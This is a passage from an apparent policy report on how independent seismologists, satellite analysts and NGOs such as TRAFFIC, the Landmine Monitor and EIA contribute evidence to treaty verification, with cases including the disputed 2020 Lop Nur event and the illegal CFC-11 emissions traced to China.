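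The Director-General passes the request to the accused state, which has up to 72 hours to explain the event. The Executive Council decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. Approval takes 30 votes however many members take part, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the Council approves, inspectors arrive within six days of the original request. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. They have 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70. They need the Council's separate approval to drill.

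The timetable is short because the evidence fades. Inspectors listen for small aftershocks around the suspected cavity and sample the soil for escaping gas. In the last step of the procedure outlined in CTBTO (2013), the states parties evaluate the findings, so the inspectors do not decide whether a state broke the treaty. The Council can penalise a state that makes a frivolous inspection request. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed the procedure in Namibia, with one team playing the inspectors and others playing the accused and accusing states.

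Neither a university seismologist nor the organisation's own staff can trigger any of this, so a government has to take up the seismologist's finding. If she used the treaty network's recordings, the government can repeat her analysis and submit it, because the rule concerns where the data came from, not who first noticed the signal. If she used her university's own station, the government has to search the network's recordings for the same minutes or present the station's data as evidence from its own technical means.

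The treaty also lets a state ask the organisation to certify a station outside the network as a "cooperating national facility" (CTBTO, 2023). At a state's request, the data centre can then use that station's data when governments discuss a suspicious event or an inspection. The university's recordings would carry more weight with this certification, but again only because a government had sponsored the station.

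### Kazakhstan, 1986

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban, arguing in part that the United States could not verify one. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, decided to show what instruments close to the Soviet test site could detect. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement in Moscow with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The American side would set up three seismic stations near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet side would set up three near the main American site, in Nevada.

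American university seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk by July, about six weeks after the signing. Stations at Bayanaul and Karasu followed, and all three were within about 200 kilometres of the test site. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing in August 1985, so the team measured background noise and the waves from earthquakes and other sources instead. The ground was quiet, and high-frequency waves crossed the region's old, rigid crust with little loss. Stations inside the country could therefore detect much smaller explosions than stations abroad. In September 1987 Soviet engineers set off chemical charges of 10 and 20 tonnes as a test, and the instruments recorded them.

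The project was valuable because it showed that the method worked and that Moscow would admit foreign scientists to a closed military region, which many in Washington had doubted. The stations were never used to police a test ban, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its explosions. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in a joint experiment. Kazakhstan now hosts stations of the treaty network, including one involved in the dispute over China.

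### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. US intelligence had already seen activity at the site. By the end of the month, US officials had told reporters that the event looked like an explosion, and the United States had asked Russia to explain it. Russia had signed the test ban less than a year earlier, and the US Senate had not yet debated ratification.

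Seismologists outside government soon disagreed. Using more stations, they placed the event under the Kara Sea, where there are no tunnels, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University compared the event's recording at Kevo, an open station in northern Finland, with the same station's recording of the last Soviet test on Novaya Zemlya in 1990. The explosion had produced strong P-waves and weak S-waves, while the 1997 event had much stronger S-waves, as an earthquake would. NORSAR also found a second, smaller event from the same area about four hours later, probably an aftershock.

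In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had found that the event was almost certainly unconnected with the activity at the test site, and was not nuclear. The officials had been mistaken partly because the trucks and equipment at the test site made a tremor nearby seem more suspicious, although neither was evidence about the other. The more accurate location removed the reason for connecting them, and anyone who doubted the Columbia analysis could download the Finnish recordings and repeat it.

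### North Korea, May 2010

The third case began in May 2010, when monitoring stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or barium, both of which nuclear fission produces. On 12 May North Korean state media had announced that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist in radioactive debris, analysed the proportions of the isotopes and the winds, and argued in a 2012 paper that North Korea had secretly set off two small explosions in April and May, with yields of 50 to 200 tonnes. He later revised this to a single explosion on 11 May.

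Columbia seismologists David Schaff, Kim and Richards then searched the recordings of Mudanjiang, an open station in north-eastern China, for the five days that De Geer had suggested. They slid the signals of North Korea's known tests along the recordings to look for a matching shape, and found none. They calculated that they should have detected any explosion of more than about a tonne set off in solid contact with the rock. Explosions of the size De Geer proposed would have needed a cavity that muffled the blast to escape detection.

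In 2015 two other seismologists, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, reported a tiny event near the test site on 12 May 2010, with a magnitude of about 1.4. They interpreted it as a nuclear test of about 3 tonnes. The Columbia group and a German colleague re-examined it with additional recordings, compared its P-waves and S-waves, and concluded in 2017 that it was an earthquake.

No government or treaty body has established that a test took place. The barium is hard to explain by an ordinary release from a reactor, but the seismic records are consistent only with a very small or well-muffled explosion, if any. The two kinds of evidence are independent and point in different directions, so comparing them does not settle the question. The dispute did show how much outsiders can do with open data. Critics published an objection to De Geer's claim within months, and their own conclusion was equally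 open to challenge.

### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory to the test ban.

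The CTBTO answered the same day. Floyd said its network had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this finding. He said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) also published remarks by its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, who said that Floyd's statement refuted the American claim.

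On 17 February the State Department's Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT, and that he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the station was PS23, which belongs to the treaty network. Floyd then said in a second, more specific statement that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, near 40.65°N 89.22°E and 41.08°N 89.63°E. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the cause was "not possible to assess" with confidence from these data alone (CTBTO, 2026).

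The second statement supports China less than the first. Li Song had taken the absence of an event "consistent with" a test as clearing his country. Floyd later said that the network could not identify an explosion, which leaves open the possibility that one occurred. His statement does not prove Yeaw's account either, and he described two events, whereas Yeaw spoke of a single explosion.

Independent seismologists took a similar view. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, said that the ratio of the waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, and only one station had recorded it. In a press release on 19 February, quoted by Liang, NORSAR said that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has observed them. It could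 not locate the event precisely, and it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. Yeaw, NORSAR and the CTBTO relied on much the same recording, so their agreement that something happened at 09:18 does little to show what it was. None of them cited radioactive debris.

The location is uncertain for the same reason. The CTBTO's two points are about 60 kilometres apart, and both are roughly 100 kilometres or more from where seismologists placed China's last acknowledged tests in 1996. The test site is very large, and the location error for such a faint signal could be tens of kilometres, so the distance does not rule out a Chinese test.

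The size of the supposed explosion is a matter of wide estimates. Seismologists often write the magnitude *m* of an explosion in hard rock as

*m* = 4.45 + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. The constant 4.45 comes from Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, and *b* is about 0.75 for large explosions and may be closer to 1 for very small ones. A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes with the lower value of *b* and 20 tonnes with the higher one. Dando's own estimate was perhaps tens of tonnes.

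Decoupling raises these numbers. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which put the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in hard rock at a factor of 20 to 40. The table gives the true yield, in tonnes, that would go undetected at each factor.

| Yield suggested by the magnitude | Hard rock, factor 20 | Hard rock, factor 40 | Salt, factor 70 |
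|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | 100 | 200 | 350 |
| 20 tonnes | 400 | 800 | 1,400 |

The yield could be anywhere from a few tonnes to more than a thousand, depending partly on geology. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, regard the area as suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang points out that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock. Kitov estimates that a 1,000-tonne explosion would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means removing about 33,500 cubic metres of material. He adds that in hard rock the vaporised material could leak to the surface through cracks and reveal the test, whereas thick salt could seal it in.

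Kitov also reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020, using 76 past events in the region as templates. The Columbia group ran the same kind of search for North Korea. The CTBTO's bulletin for those three days lists one event in the area, of magnitude 3.87, which he considers too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. His search found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred in the middle of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial activity. An analyst still has to review them, and Kitov did not identify any of them as the 09:18 signals.

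By his figures, the CTBTO's bulletin is complete for this region only down to about magnitude 4, which explains why other public searches missed the smaller event. Rodgers and Bermudez checked several geological databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres from the site, apparently the one in the bulletin, since the times agree to the minute. They took the gap in the catalogues as support for the CTBTO's first statement. But a magnitude 2.75 event would usually be missing from such catalogues whether it was natural or not.

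A larger event in the same area was easier to study. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, examined a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site and found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. Its waves were about 100 times larger than those from a magnitude 2.75 event at the same distance, and stations as far away as Alaska recorded them well.

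If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the recording from Kazakhstan would have been valid grounds for requesting an inspection. The United States would have needed to win 30 votes with a signal from one station and choose where inspectors should look. A single inspection area could not have covered both of the CTBTO's points, because they are more than 50 kilometres apart, the greatest width the treaty allows. The accusation became public more than five years later, when any xenon would long since have decayed.

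Data from inside China might have narrowed the possibilities. In a 2020 report, the US State Department complained that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had evidence beyond the public seismic readings. As of late 2026, no independent body has confirmed or ruled out a test.

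### Satellite images of four test sites

Seismometers record a nuclear explosion after it has happened, but satellite images can show preparations for one. To find out how much they can show, Open Nuclear Network worked with VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, to monitor four test sites from July 2023 to March 2024. *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* (Shin, Richard and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

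They first collected published descriptions of each site and listed signs of a coming test, such as fresh spoil outside a tunnel. They then ordered images of small areas of interest, detailed enough to show objects half a metre across, and coarser images to look for activity elsewhere. Novaya Zemlya is dark in midwinter, so between November and February they relied on radar satellites. Comparing radar images taken from the same angle on different dates reveals small changes in the ground.

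| Site | What the analysts saw | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Punggye-ri, North Korea | Maintenance, with minor activity at one restored tunnel | On standby; a test might need little further visible work |
| Nevada, United States | Maintenance and modernisation | Consistent with stated US policy |
| Novaya Zemlya, Russia | Modernisation; at least six tunnels that look usable from outside | Consistent with Russia's stated aim of staying ready to test |
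| Lop Nur, China | A new tunnel, vertical drilling and possibly another excavation | Purpose unclear; China wants to keep some readiness |

They found no sign of an imminent test at any of the four sites. They could not rule out very small experiments, because these take place underground and leave little or nothing visible in satellite images. In Nevada, they found it nearly impossible to tell from images whether a tunnel experiment used conventional explosives or nuclear material. Activity there was still easier to interpret than at the other sites, because official publications gave them much more information about Nevada.

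Rodgers and Bermudez ran into the same limit when they looked for the alleged Chinese test. They saw no significant change between images of the northern tunnel area taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the event. The test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without marking the surface.

Satellite images are most useful when combined with seismic data. A seismic network may place an event within an area of hundreds of square kilometres, and a before-and-after comparison can find a collapsed slope or a new crater inside it. If images show fresh drilling at a site, seismologists have a reason to search the network's recordings for signals that match templates. Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification*, add that governments can share commercial images and non-specialists can understand them,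 which would help when one state asks another for an explanation. Inspectors could also use images to plan their route and recognise equipment that has moved, a use the CTBTO has envisaged since a field exercise in 2014.

The same presentation proposes imagery as additional evidence for an inspection request, but this fits awkwardly with the treaty. Article IV commits states to examining satellite monitoring as a possible future technology, but the organisation has not made it a formal part of verification. A government could argue that pictures it bought and analysed came from its national technical means. The treaty does not settle whether pictures bought and published by a private group would qualify, so a cautious government would submit them with seismic data.

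### Many stations, and the smallest explosions

Outside groups have been better at monitoring the test ban than at finding hidden factories, mainly because seismic waves from an underground explosion cross national borders. Stations owned by different governments and universities record the waves on all sides. A fault in one station's instruments does not affect the recordings at others, and a government that wanted to fake or suppress the record of an earthquake would have to alter archives in dozens of countries. Seismologists can also test their methods on records of known explosions before relying on them. They publish their recordings and reasoning, so rival groups can look for errors.

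Almost all of these advantages depend on the size of the event. A large explosion registers at hundreds of stations, while the 2020 signal was clear enough to analyse at only one. Identifying the cause of an event takes a stronger signal than detecting it, and the 2020 signal was strong enough only for detection. Liang quotes a 2020 report in which two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory say that templates from known test sites could let the network detect explosions of a few tonnes. A new test at a different place, or in a cavity, would match the old templates less well.

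Tests too small for the network to detect can still have military value. According to the National Academies, as summarised by Liang, tests below 100 tonnes can help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help improve implosion designs. Much of this range falls below the network's 500-tonne threshold, even without decoupling. The network's designers aimed for a threshold of 1,000 tonnes, so it already performs better than planned, and Floyd expects further gains as instruments and software improve. He also told Kommersant that it will never register explosions with yields near zero, because it was not designed to.

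The parties also dispute what counts as a nuclear explosion at the lowest yields. The CTBTO's Group of Eminent Persons, a panel of former officials and experts, said (CTBTO 2019) that all signatories share a "zero-yield" understanding of the ban. Rodgers and Bermudez object that the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion, and that the line between a permitted experiment and a tiny self-sustaining chain reaction is technically hard to draw. Even a perfect seismic record could not show which side of that line an experiment fell on. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the five recognised nuclear powers agree on a definition and that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites.

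## Treaties that give outside monitors a formal role

The nuclear test ban and IAEA safeguards give public information different standing, meaning the role that a treaty's rules assign to a source of information or its author. Under the test ban, a seismologist who identifies an explosion needs a government to bring her finding into the treaty system, whereas an IAEA analyst can put a chemist's article on file without asking anyone. Standing does not depend on accuracy, and an organisation with an official role can be wrong.

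There are four degrees of standing:

- none, where the rules offer no route for the information, so its author can only publish it and hope that governments react;
- entry through a state, where a government has to take up the finding and submit it, as with the seismologist;
- entry at a secretariat's discretion, where staff may use the information but have no duty to read it or to answer its author, as at the IAEA;
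- an assigned role, where the parties name an outside organisation, give it a task and consider its reports.

The Egyptian papers led to an IAEA inquiry, but the people who wrote them gained no standing in it. Supporters of citizen reporting wanted treaties to recognise the people who provide information as well as the information itself.

### From Szilard to Rotblat

In 1946 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, argued in an essay called "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?" that citizens, including scientists, could help check whether governments kept nuclear agreements. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces what became of the idea. Several writers took it up in the 1950s and 1960s, including Seymour Melman, who edited a 1958 book on disarmament inspection with a chapter on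 "inspection by the people". But Americans worried about spying, and governments were secretly developing surveillance aircraft and then satellites, and having satellites reduced their need for help from the other side's citizens.

Joseph Rotblat, another Manhattan Project physicist and a co-founder of the Pugwash movement of scientists for disarmament, revived the idea in 1992 and named it societal verification. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme had just shown that IAEA inspectors could miss years of work. Rotblat expected verification to be harder once nuclear-armed states had promised to disarm, and he doubted that better instruments alone would be enough. He wanted a treaty to give citizens the right and the duty to report their own state's violations, and to give legal protection to those who did.

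He had two groups in mind. Insiders work in the relevant laboratories and industries, or belong to watchdog organisations of scientists, and could notice unusual recruitment, equipment purchases, a change in the kind of research under way, or uranium moving in and out of storage. Outsiders live near the sites and could report new construction, nuclear transports, and effects on the land and their communities.

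An insider could answer questions that satellites can't. Someone who works in the tunnels at Isfahan would know whether the containers of uranium are still there. But if she reported a violation, the government she accused would control the police and courts that were supposed to protect her. A treaty's protection for people like her would therefore be weakest in states that cheat and punish dissent, where it matters most. Rotblat and earlier advocates recognised this danger and hoped people would come to feel responsible to an international community as well as to their country. Al-Sayed and colleagues leave open how a citizen should weigh those loyalties.

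A general duty to report would also produce many mistaken reports. In the hypothetical example of 200 sites, even a competent monitor raised more false alarms than true ones, and untrained citizens would presumably do worse. A treaty body would need staff to sort the reports and a way to follow them up without revealing who sent them.

Today's outside analysts only partly fit Rotblat's idea of citizens monitoring their own governments. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the American group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, came close in 1984 when it published the first volume of its *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, an independent account of the US arsenal. But the Middlebury team that located Kangson was monitoring a foreign government, and Al-Sayed and colleagues criticise the field for concentrating on countries that already worry Washington and its allies.

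### The Rotblat clause

Supporters of societal verification had a chance to write it into law in 2017, when governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations. Each party to the treaty undertakes never to develop, test, produce, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons (NPT Briefing Book, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). In June 2017, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) argued in *Arms Control Today* that the talks were an opportunity to set guidelines for the greatest possible transparency in a future world without nuclear weapons. They also submitted a working paper to the conference.

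Al-Sayed and colleagues cite these two papers for the proposed "Rotblat clause", which would have prescribed mechanisms for societal verification and protections for the people involved. Glaser and Mian, who were among the clause's proponents, report that the negotiators did not agree to it but do not explain why.

One difficulty was that a government accepting the clause would have had to protect citizens who disclosed military secrets, which most countries punish as a crime. Another was that no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, so the clause would at first have bound only governments with no warheads to hide. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021 without the clause. According to Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* (2025), the parties scheduled their first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026, where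 a government could raise the idea again.

### TRAFFIC and the ivory database

An outside monitor has had an assigned role in wildlife law for almost thirty years. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), concluded in 1973, controls cross-border trade in wild animals and plants. In 1992 TRAFFIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies this trade, set up a database of ivory seizures. According to CITES's *SC61 Doc. 44.5*, the parties to the convention recognised the database in 1997. It grew into the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS), which holds records of seizures since 1989. TRAFFIC manages the system in collaboration with the convention's Secretariat, and a technical advisory group oversees it.

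The data come mainly from governments. Each party should report every seizure of ivory or other elephant products, giving the date, the agency that made the seizure, and the type and quantity of goods. In January 2026 the Secretariat reminded the parties to report each seizure within 90 days, or by 31 March for seizures made the previous year, according to World Trade Scanner's *CITES Urges Countries to Report All Ivory Seizures for 2025* (2026).

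The number of seizures a country records depends on its policing and reporting as well as on the amount of smuggling, so the raw numbers are misleading. Suppose smugglers move 100 loads of ivory through each of two countries. The first seizes 20 loads and reports them all, while the second seizes 5 and reports 2. The raw records would make the better-policed country look ten times worse.

TRAFFIC therefore adjusts the figures with estimates of how well each country catches smugglers and reports what it catches. It then uses cluster analysis to group countries with similar patterns. Interpreting the groups requires some judgement, as well as knowledge of smuggling routes and markets.

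The convention's Standing Committee uses these groups to identify countries that should draw up a National Ivory Action Plan, a list of steps against illegal trade. Countries in the process fall into category A if they are most affected by the trade, B if they are markedly affected, and C if they are less affected.

A state named in TRAFFIC's analysis can respond at several points. Since October 2020 it has been able to check the data online to see whether another country's seizure implicates it. Amendments that CITES put before its parties in November 2022 would also let a state have data about it excluded from the analysis. After the analysis, the Secretariat asks the state for an explanation. In 2013 the parties told the Secretariat to seek explanations, if it could raise the money, from eight countries that TRAFFIC had classed as of "secondary concern", including Egypt, Nigeria and Mozambique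 (CITES). Under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP16)*, the Secretariat may also send a mission, in consultation with the state, to check on the ground. The Secretariat reports to the Standing Committee, which decides on any measures.

Neither the committee nor the Secretariat has to follow TRAFFIC's data. In *National Ivory Action Plan Process* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London-based group that investigates environmental crime, supports the Secretariat's recommendations on China and the United Arab Emirates, which took TRAFFIC's findings into account. But EIA objects that the Secretariat recommended nothing on Angola or Mozambique, although TRAFFIC's report gave reasons for moving both to a more serious category. The Emirates joined the action plan process in 2025. Vietnam had by then been in it for a decade, so an action plan does not guarantee a quick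 remedy.

TRAFFIC was appointed without secure funding. CITES's *Review of the ETIS Programme* (2022) puts the programme's minimum cost for 2022 to 2024 at $1,268,456 and describes a significant shortfall. A project financed by the European Union covered part of the cost, and TRAFFIC raised other funds itself. The independent consultants who did the review found that uncertain funding had made planning short-term and reactive. In December 2025 the parties ordered further work on one of the review's priority recommendations, but only if outside money could be found (CITES's *Implementation of priority recommendation 7 from the review of the ETIS Programme* (2025)).

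Some governments had objected that TRAFFIC, which also campaigns for conservation, should not run the ETIS database. The consultants interviewed more than fifty people, consulted 15 parties, and studied the analysis. They found TRAFFIC objective in its use of the data and rated the system's performance "Satisfactory". They also noted that ETIS was not designed to establish causes or justify compliance measures, although the parties had no other system that could inform such decisions. They asked why the action-plan categories used unadjusted figures when the trend and cluster analyses used adjusted ones. Unadjusted figures could put a country with diligent customs officers in a worse category than it deserves.

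### The Landmine Monitor

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines and requires parties to clear mined land within ten years. Its parties gave no outside organisation a task like TRAFFIC's, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines started its own monitoring. Its Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor has reported on mines since 1999 and on cluster munitions since 2010, and calls itself the "de-facto monitoring regime" for the treaties on both weapons.

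The campaign appointed the Monitor and raises the money for it, some of which has come from governments that support the treaty. According to ICBL's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, the Monitor's researchers form a worldwide network, and most live in the countries they cover. Of these monitors, this one comes closest to Rotblat's citizens. Mines also suit the method because people on the spot can count casualties, visit clearance work and ask officials about stockpiles without needing access to a secret laboratory.

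Most of these researchers are also campaigners, and the ICBL-CMC, the joint organisation that now runs the Monitor, uses its findings to lobby governments. The Monitor does not have to seem neutral about the treaty, and a hostile government can dismiss it as an interested party. Readers therefore have reason to check the evidence for each claim, which is easier because the Monitor publishes its annual reports and country profiles online.

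A state that the Monitor accuses can correct the facts, speak at the next meeting of the parties, or say nothing. The treaty requires it to answer only if another party sends it a formal request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. The Monitor cannot make that request, but a government may use the Monitor's findings to decide whether to make one.

The campaign also attends the parties' meetings, where it can present the findings itself. In September 2003 it told the parties that, according to the Monitor, help for survivors was inadequate in 48 of the 65 countries that reported new casualties, and it warned that many parties would struggle to meet the clearance deadline (ICBL, 2003). Statements like these put pressure on governments, but no procedure obliges anyone to respond. The Monitor's effect is also hard to separate from that of the campaign around it.

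### Banned CFC-11 in China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which was once widely used to make insulating foam. All production for such uses should have ended by 2010. Governments report their own production and consumption, so a factory that its government did not know about or did not report would be missing from the figures, even though it would still add gas to the air.

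Two networks of measuring stations at remote sites, one American and one international, track CFC-11 in the atmosphere. The gas breaks down slowly, so its concentration should fall at a predictable rate once emissions decline. According to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), the concentration fell by 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only about 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres also grew, so most of the new emissions were probably coming from the north. Scientists calculated that emissions in 2014–2016 averaged 67,000 tonnes a year, about 13,000 tonnes more than in 2002–2012, and published the finding in *Nature* in May 2018.

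EIA researchers then looked for the source in China by posing as buyers of foam chemicals. They contacted 21 companies according to McLaughlin (2018), or 25 according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*. Both say that 18 were using CFC-11, and EIA placed those companies in ten provinces. Traders said that most of the Chinese industry still used the gas because it was cheaper and made better foam. Some companies made it themselves, and others bought it from factories whose location they would not reveal.

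EIA's *Blowing It* (July 2018) claims to demonstrate "conclusively" that use of CFC-11 was widespread. The evidence was strong for the 18 companies but weaker for the industry as a whole, because EIA had not chosen the companies at random and traders have a reason to tell customers that everyone does the same. In November EIA published independent laboratory tests of foam samples that companies had supplied (EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*). The tests found CFC-11, which confirmed that at least those companies' claims were true, but the tests could not show how much of the gas China was releasing.

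Stations downwind of a region measure the polluted air that reaches them, and scientists combine the concentrations with wind data to estimate how much the region emitted. Chipperfield and colleagues report that emissions from eastern China rose by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017. That was 60% of the global increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points, so the region may have caused anywhere from a fifth of the increase to all of it. They concluded that new production was the likely cause, because leaks from old foam and equipment could not explain the rise.

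The atmospheric measurements and EIA's evidence from the ground corroborate each other well. EIA used the atmospheric findings to decide what to investigate, but errors in one kind of evidence could not have caused errors in the other. A faulty air monitor would not explain CFC-11 in a piece of foam, and a trader's exaggerated claims could not have changed the readings on a remote island.

EIA and the atmospheric scientists had very different standing. EIA was self-appointed and funded by its own supporters. It could attend the parties' meetings, and it timed its report to appear just before a working group met in Vienna. *Summary of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Ripley, Kantai and colleagues, 2018) records it speaking at the full meeting in Quito that November. The scientists had an official channel, the protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel. In *Decision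 XXX/3* (Ozone Secretariat), the parties thanked "the scientific community", mentioned neither EIA nor China, and asked the panel for a summary report on the increase. They asked a second panel, on technology and economics, to look into possible sources.

China's government responded mainly through its own enforcement, inspecting foam manufacturers around the country and acknowledging some illegal use. The parties never formally accused China by name. A year later, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any party that found it had exceeded its limits to describe the circumstances. This wording let China explain itself without admitting that it was the subject, but it also let any other country with illegal production stay silent.

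Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly a quarter, and emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement helped. Some of the decline in production may have begun earlier, because eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, dropped around 2017. EIA (2021) welcomed the fall but pointed out that nobody knew how much CFC-11 remained in the new foam, which will leak it for years. The parties have since adopted further decisions to improve atmospheric monitoring.

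### What an assigned role gains and costs

| | TRAFFIC (ivory) | Landmine Monitor | EIA (CFC-11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | The parties to CITES, in 1997 | The International Campaign to Ban Landmines | Itself |
| Standing | Assigned role | None in the treaty; the campaign speaks at meetings | None in the treaty; speaks at meetings |
| Who pays | Project grants, including EU money, and funds TRAFFIC raises | The campaign's donors, including governments | Its own supporters |
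| How an accused state answers | Checks the data, replies to the Secretariat, may receive a mission | As it likes, unless another party makes a formal request | By its own inspections and reports to the parties |
| What followed | National action plans | Pressure at meetings, no set follow-up | Two general decisions by the parties, enforcement in China, lower emissions |

Because TRAFFIC has a formal role, customs services in most of the world have a reason to send it records that no outsider could collect. The parties also consider its findings at regular meetings, the Secretariat uses them to identify which states to question, and a state that does not like where they place it has a procedure for contesting that. The Landmine Monitor and EIA, by contrast, have to win attention each time they publish.

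This arrangement makes TRAFFIC dependent on the governments it monitors, which supply the seizure data and can withhold them. The governments own the detailed records, and TRAFFIC needs their consent to release them to outsiders. Governments can read the computer code for the analysis but do not have the data needed to run it, and one of the consultants also had trouble running it. A critic of the ivory analysis therefore has to trust TRAFFIC, the advisory group and the Secretariat, whereas a seismologist can download the recordings behind a disputed finding and repeat the work.

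States also have a say in what TRAFFIC collects. China sat on the group of parties that supervises the system and, with the Netherlands, offered to pay for its review. China opposed the draft review's specific reference to ivory seized inside a country and wanted the nationality of suspects left out. It also wanted outside grants to remain the main source of funds, which meant TRAFFIC would have to seek new funding every few years. The consultants did not accept all the changes that governments proposed, and the Secretariat continued to argue that domestic seizures should count. Such disagreements are ordinary in a committee, but EIA did not have to negotiate its investigation with governments in this way.

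An official monitor would also struggle to use EIA's undercover methods. If TRAFFIC sent staff to pose as ivory buyers in a country whose customs service supplies its data, it could lose that data. TRAFFIC's role is to report what the figures show, and the parties decide how to respond. A treaty could leave undercover work to groups like EIA and have an official panel check their claims. This is roughly what happened with CFC-11, although nobody planned it. It worked because the banned gas escaped into air that anyone could sample. Smuggled ivory leaves no such trace, so the authorities learn about a shipment only if someone opens the container.

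## Why states dispute evidence from outside monitors

China cracked down on illegal CFC-11 without any other government formally accusing it by name. States that are accused usually dispute the accusation, and they often attack the people who gathered the evidence as well as the evidence itself. A treaty body therefore needs legitimacy to act on an outside finding, meaning that the parties, including the accused state, accept the finding as fair and agree that the body may act on it.

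A state that is cheating has every reason to reject even a sound finding, so a treaty body cannot wait for that state's agreement before it acts. The reactions of governments with no stake in the dispute are a better guide to how legitimate a finding is. These governments may back the treaty body, or they may abstain because they suspect that a rival of the accused state arranged the accusation.

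The argument for acting on outside evidence depends on five conditions:

- the finding is accurate;
- other people can check the method;
- the monitor chose its targets impartially;
- the author is accountable for mistakes;
- the accused state can reply before anyone acts.

If all five conditions hold, the accused state has little left to dispute except the treaty itself. Milder steps don't require all five. A credible report of unknown origin may justify a confidential letter asking for an explanation, because replying takes an innocent state some staff time. A formal finding of non-compliance can lead to sanctions, so the accused state's allies will look for whichever condition is missing.

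### Accuracy and the satellite images of 1993

The simplest objection is that the finding is wrong, and sometimes it is. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States cited documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA examined them and told the Security Council that they were not authentic. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2020) cites this episode to show that the Agency does not simply believe what powerful governments tell it. Checking the documents kept the Agency from relying on false evidence in its own conclusions, but it could not stop governments from acting without the Agency, and the invasion went ahead within two weeks.

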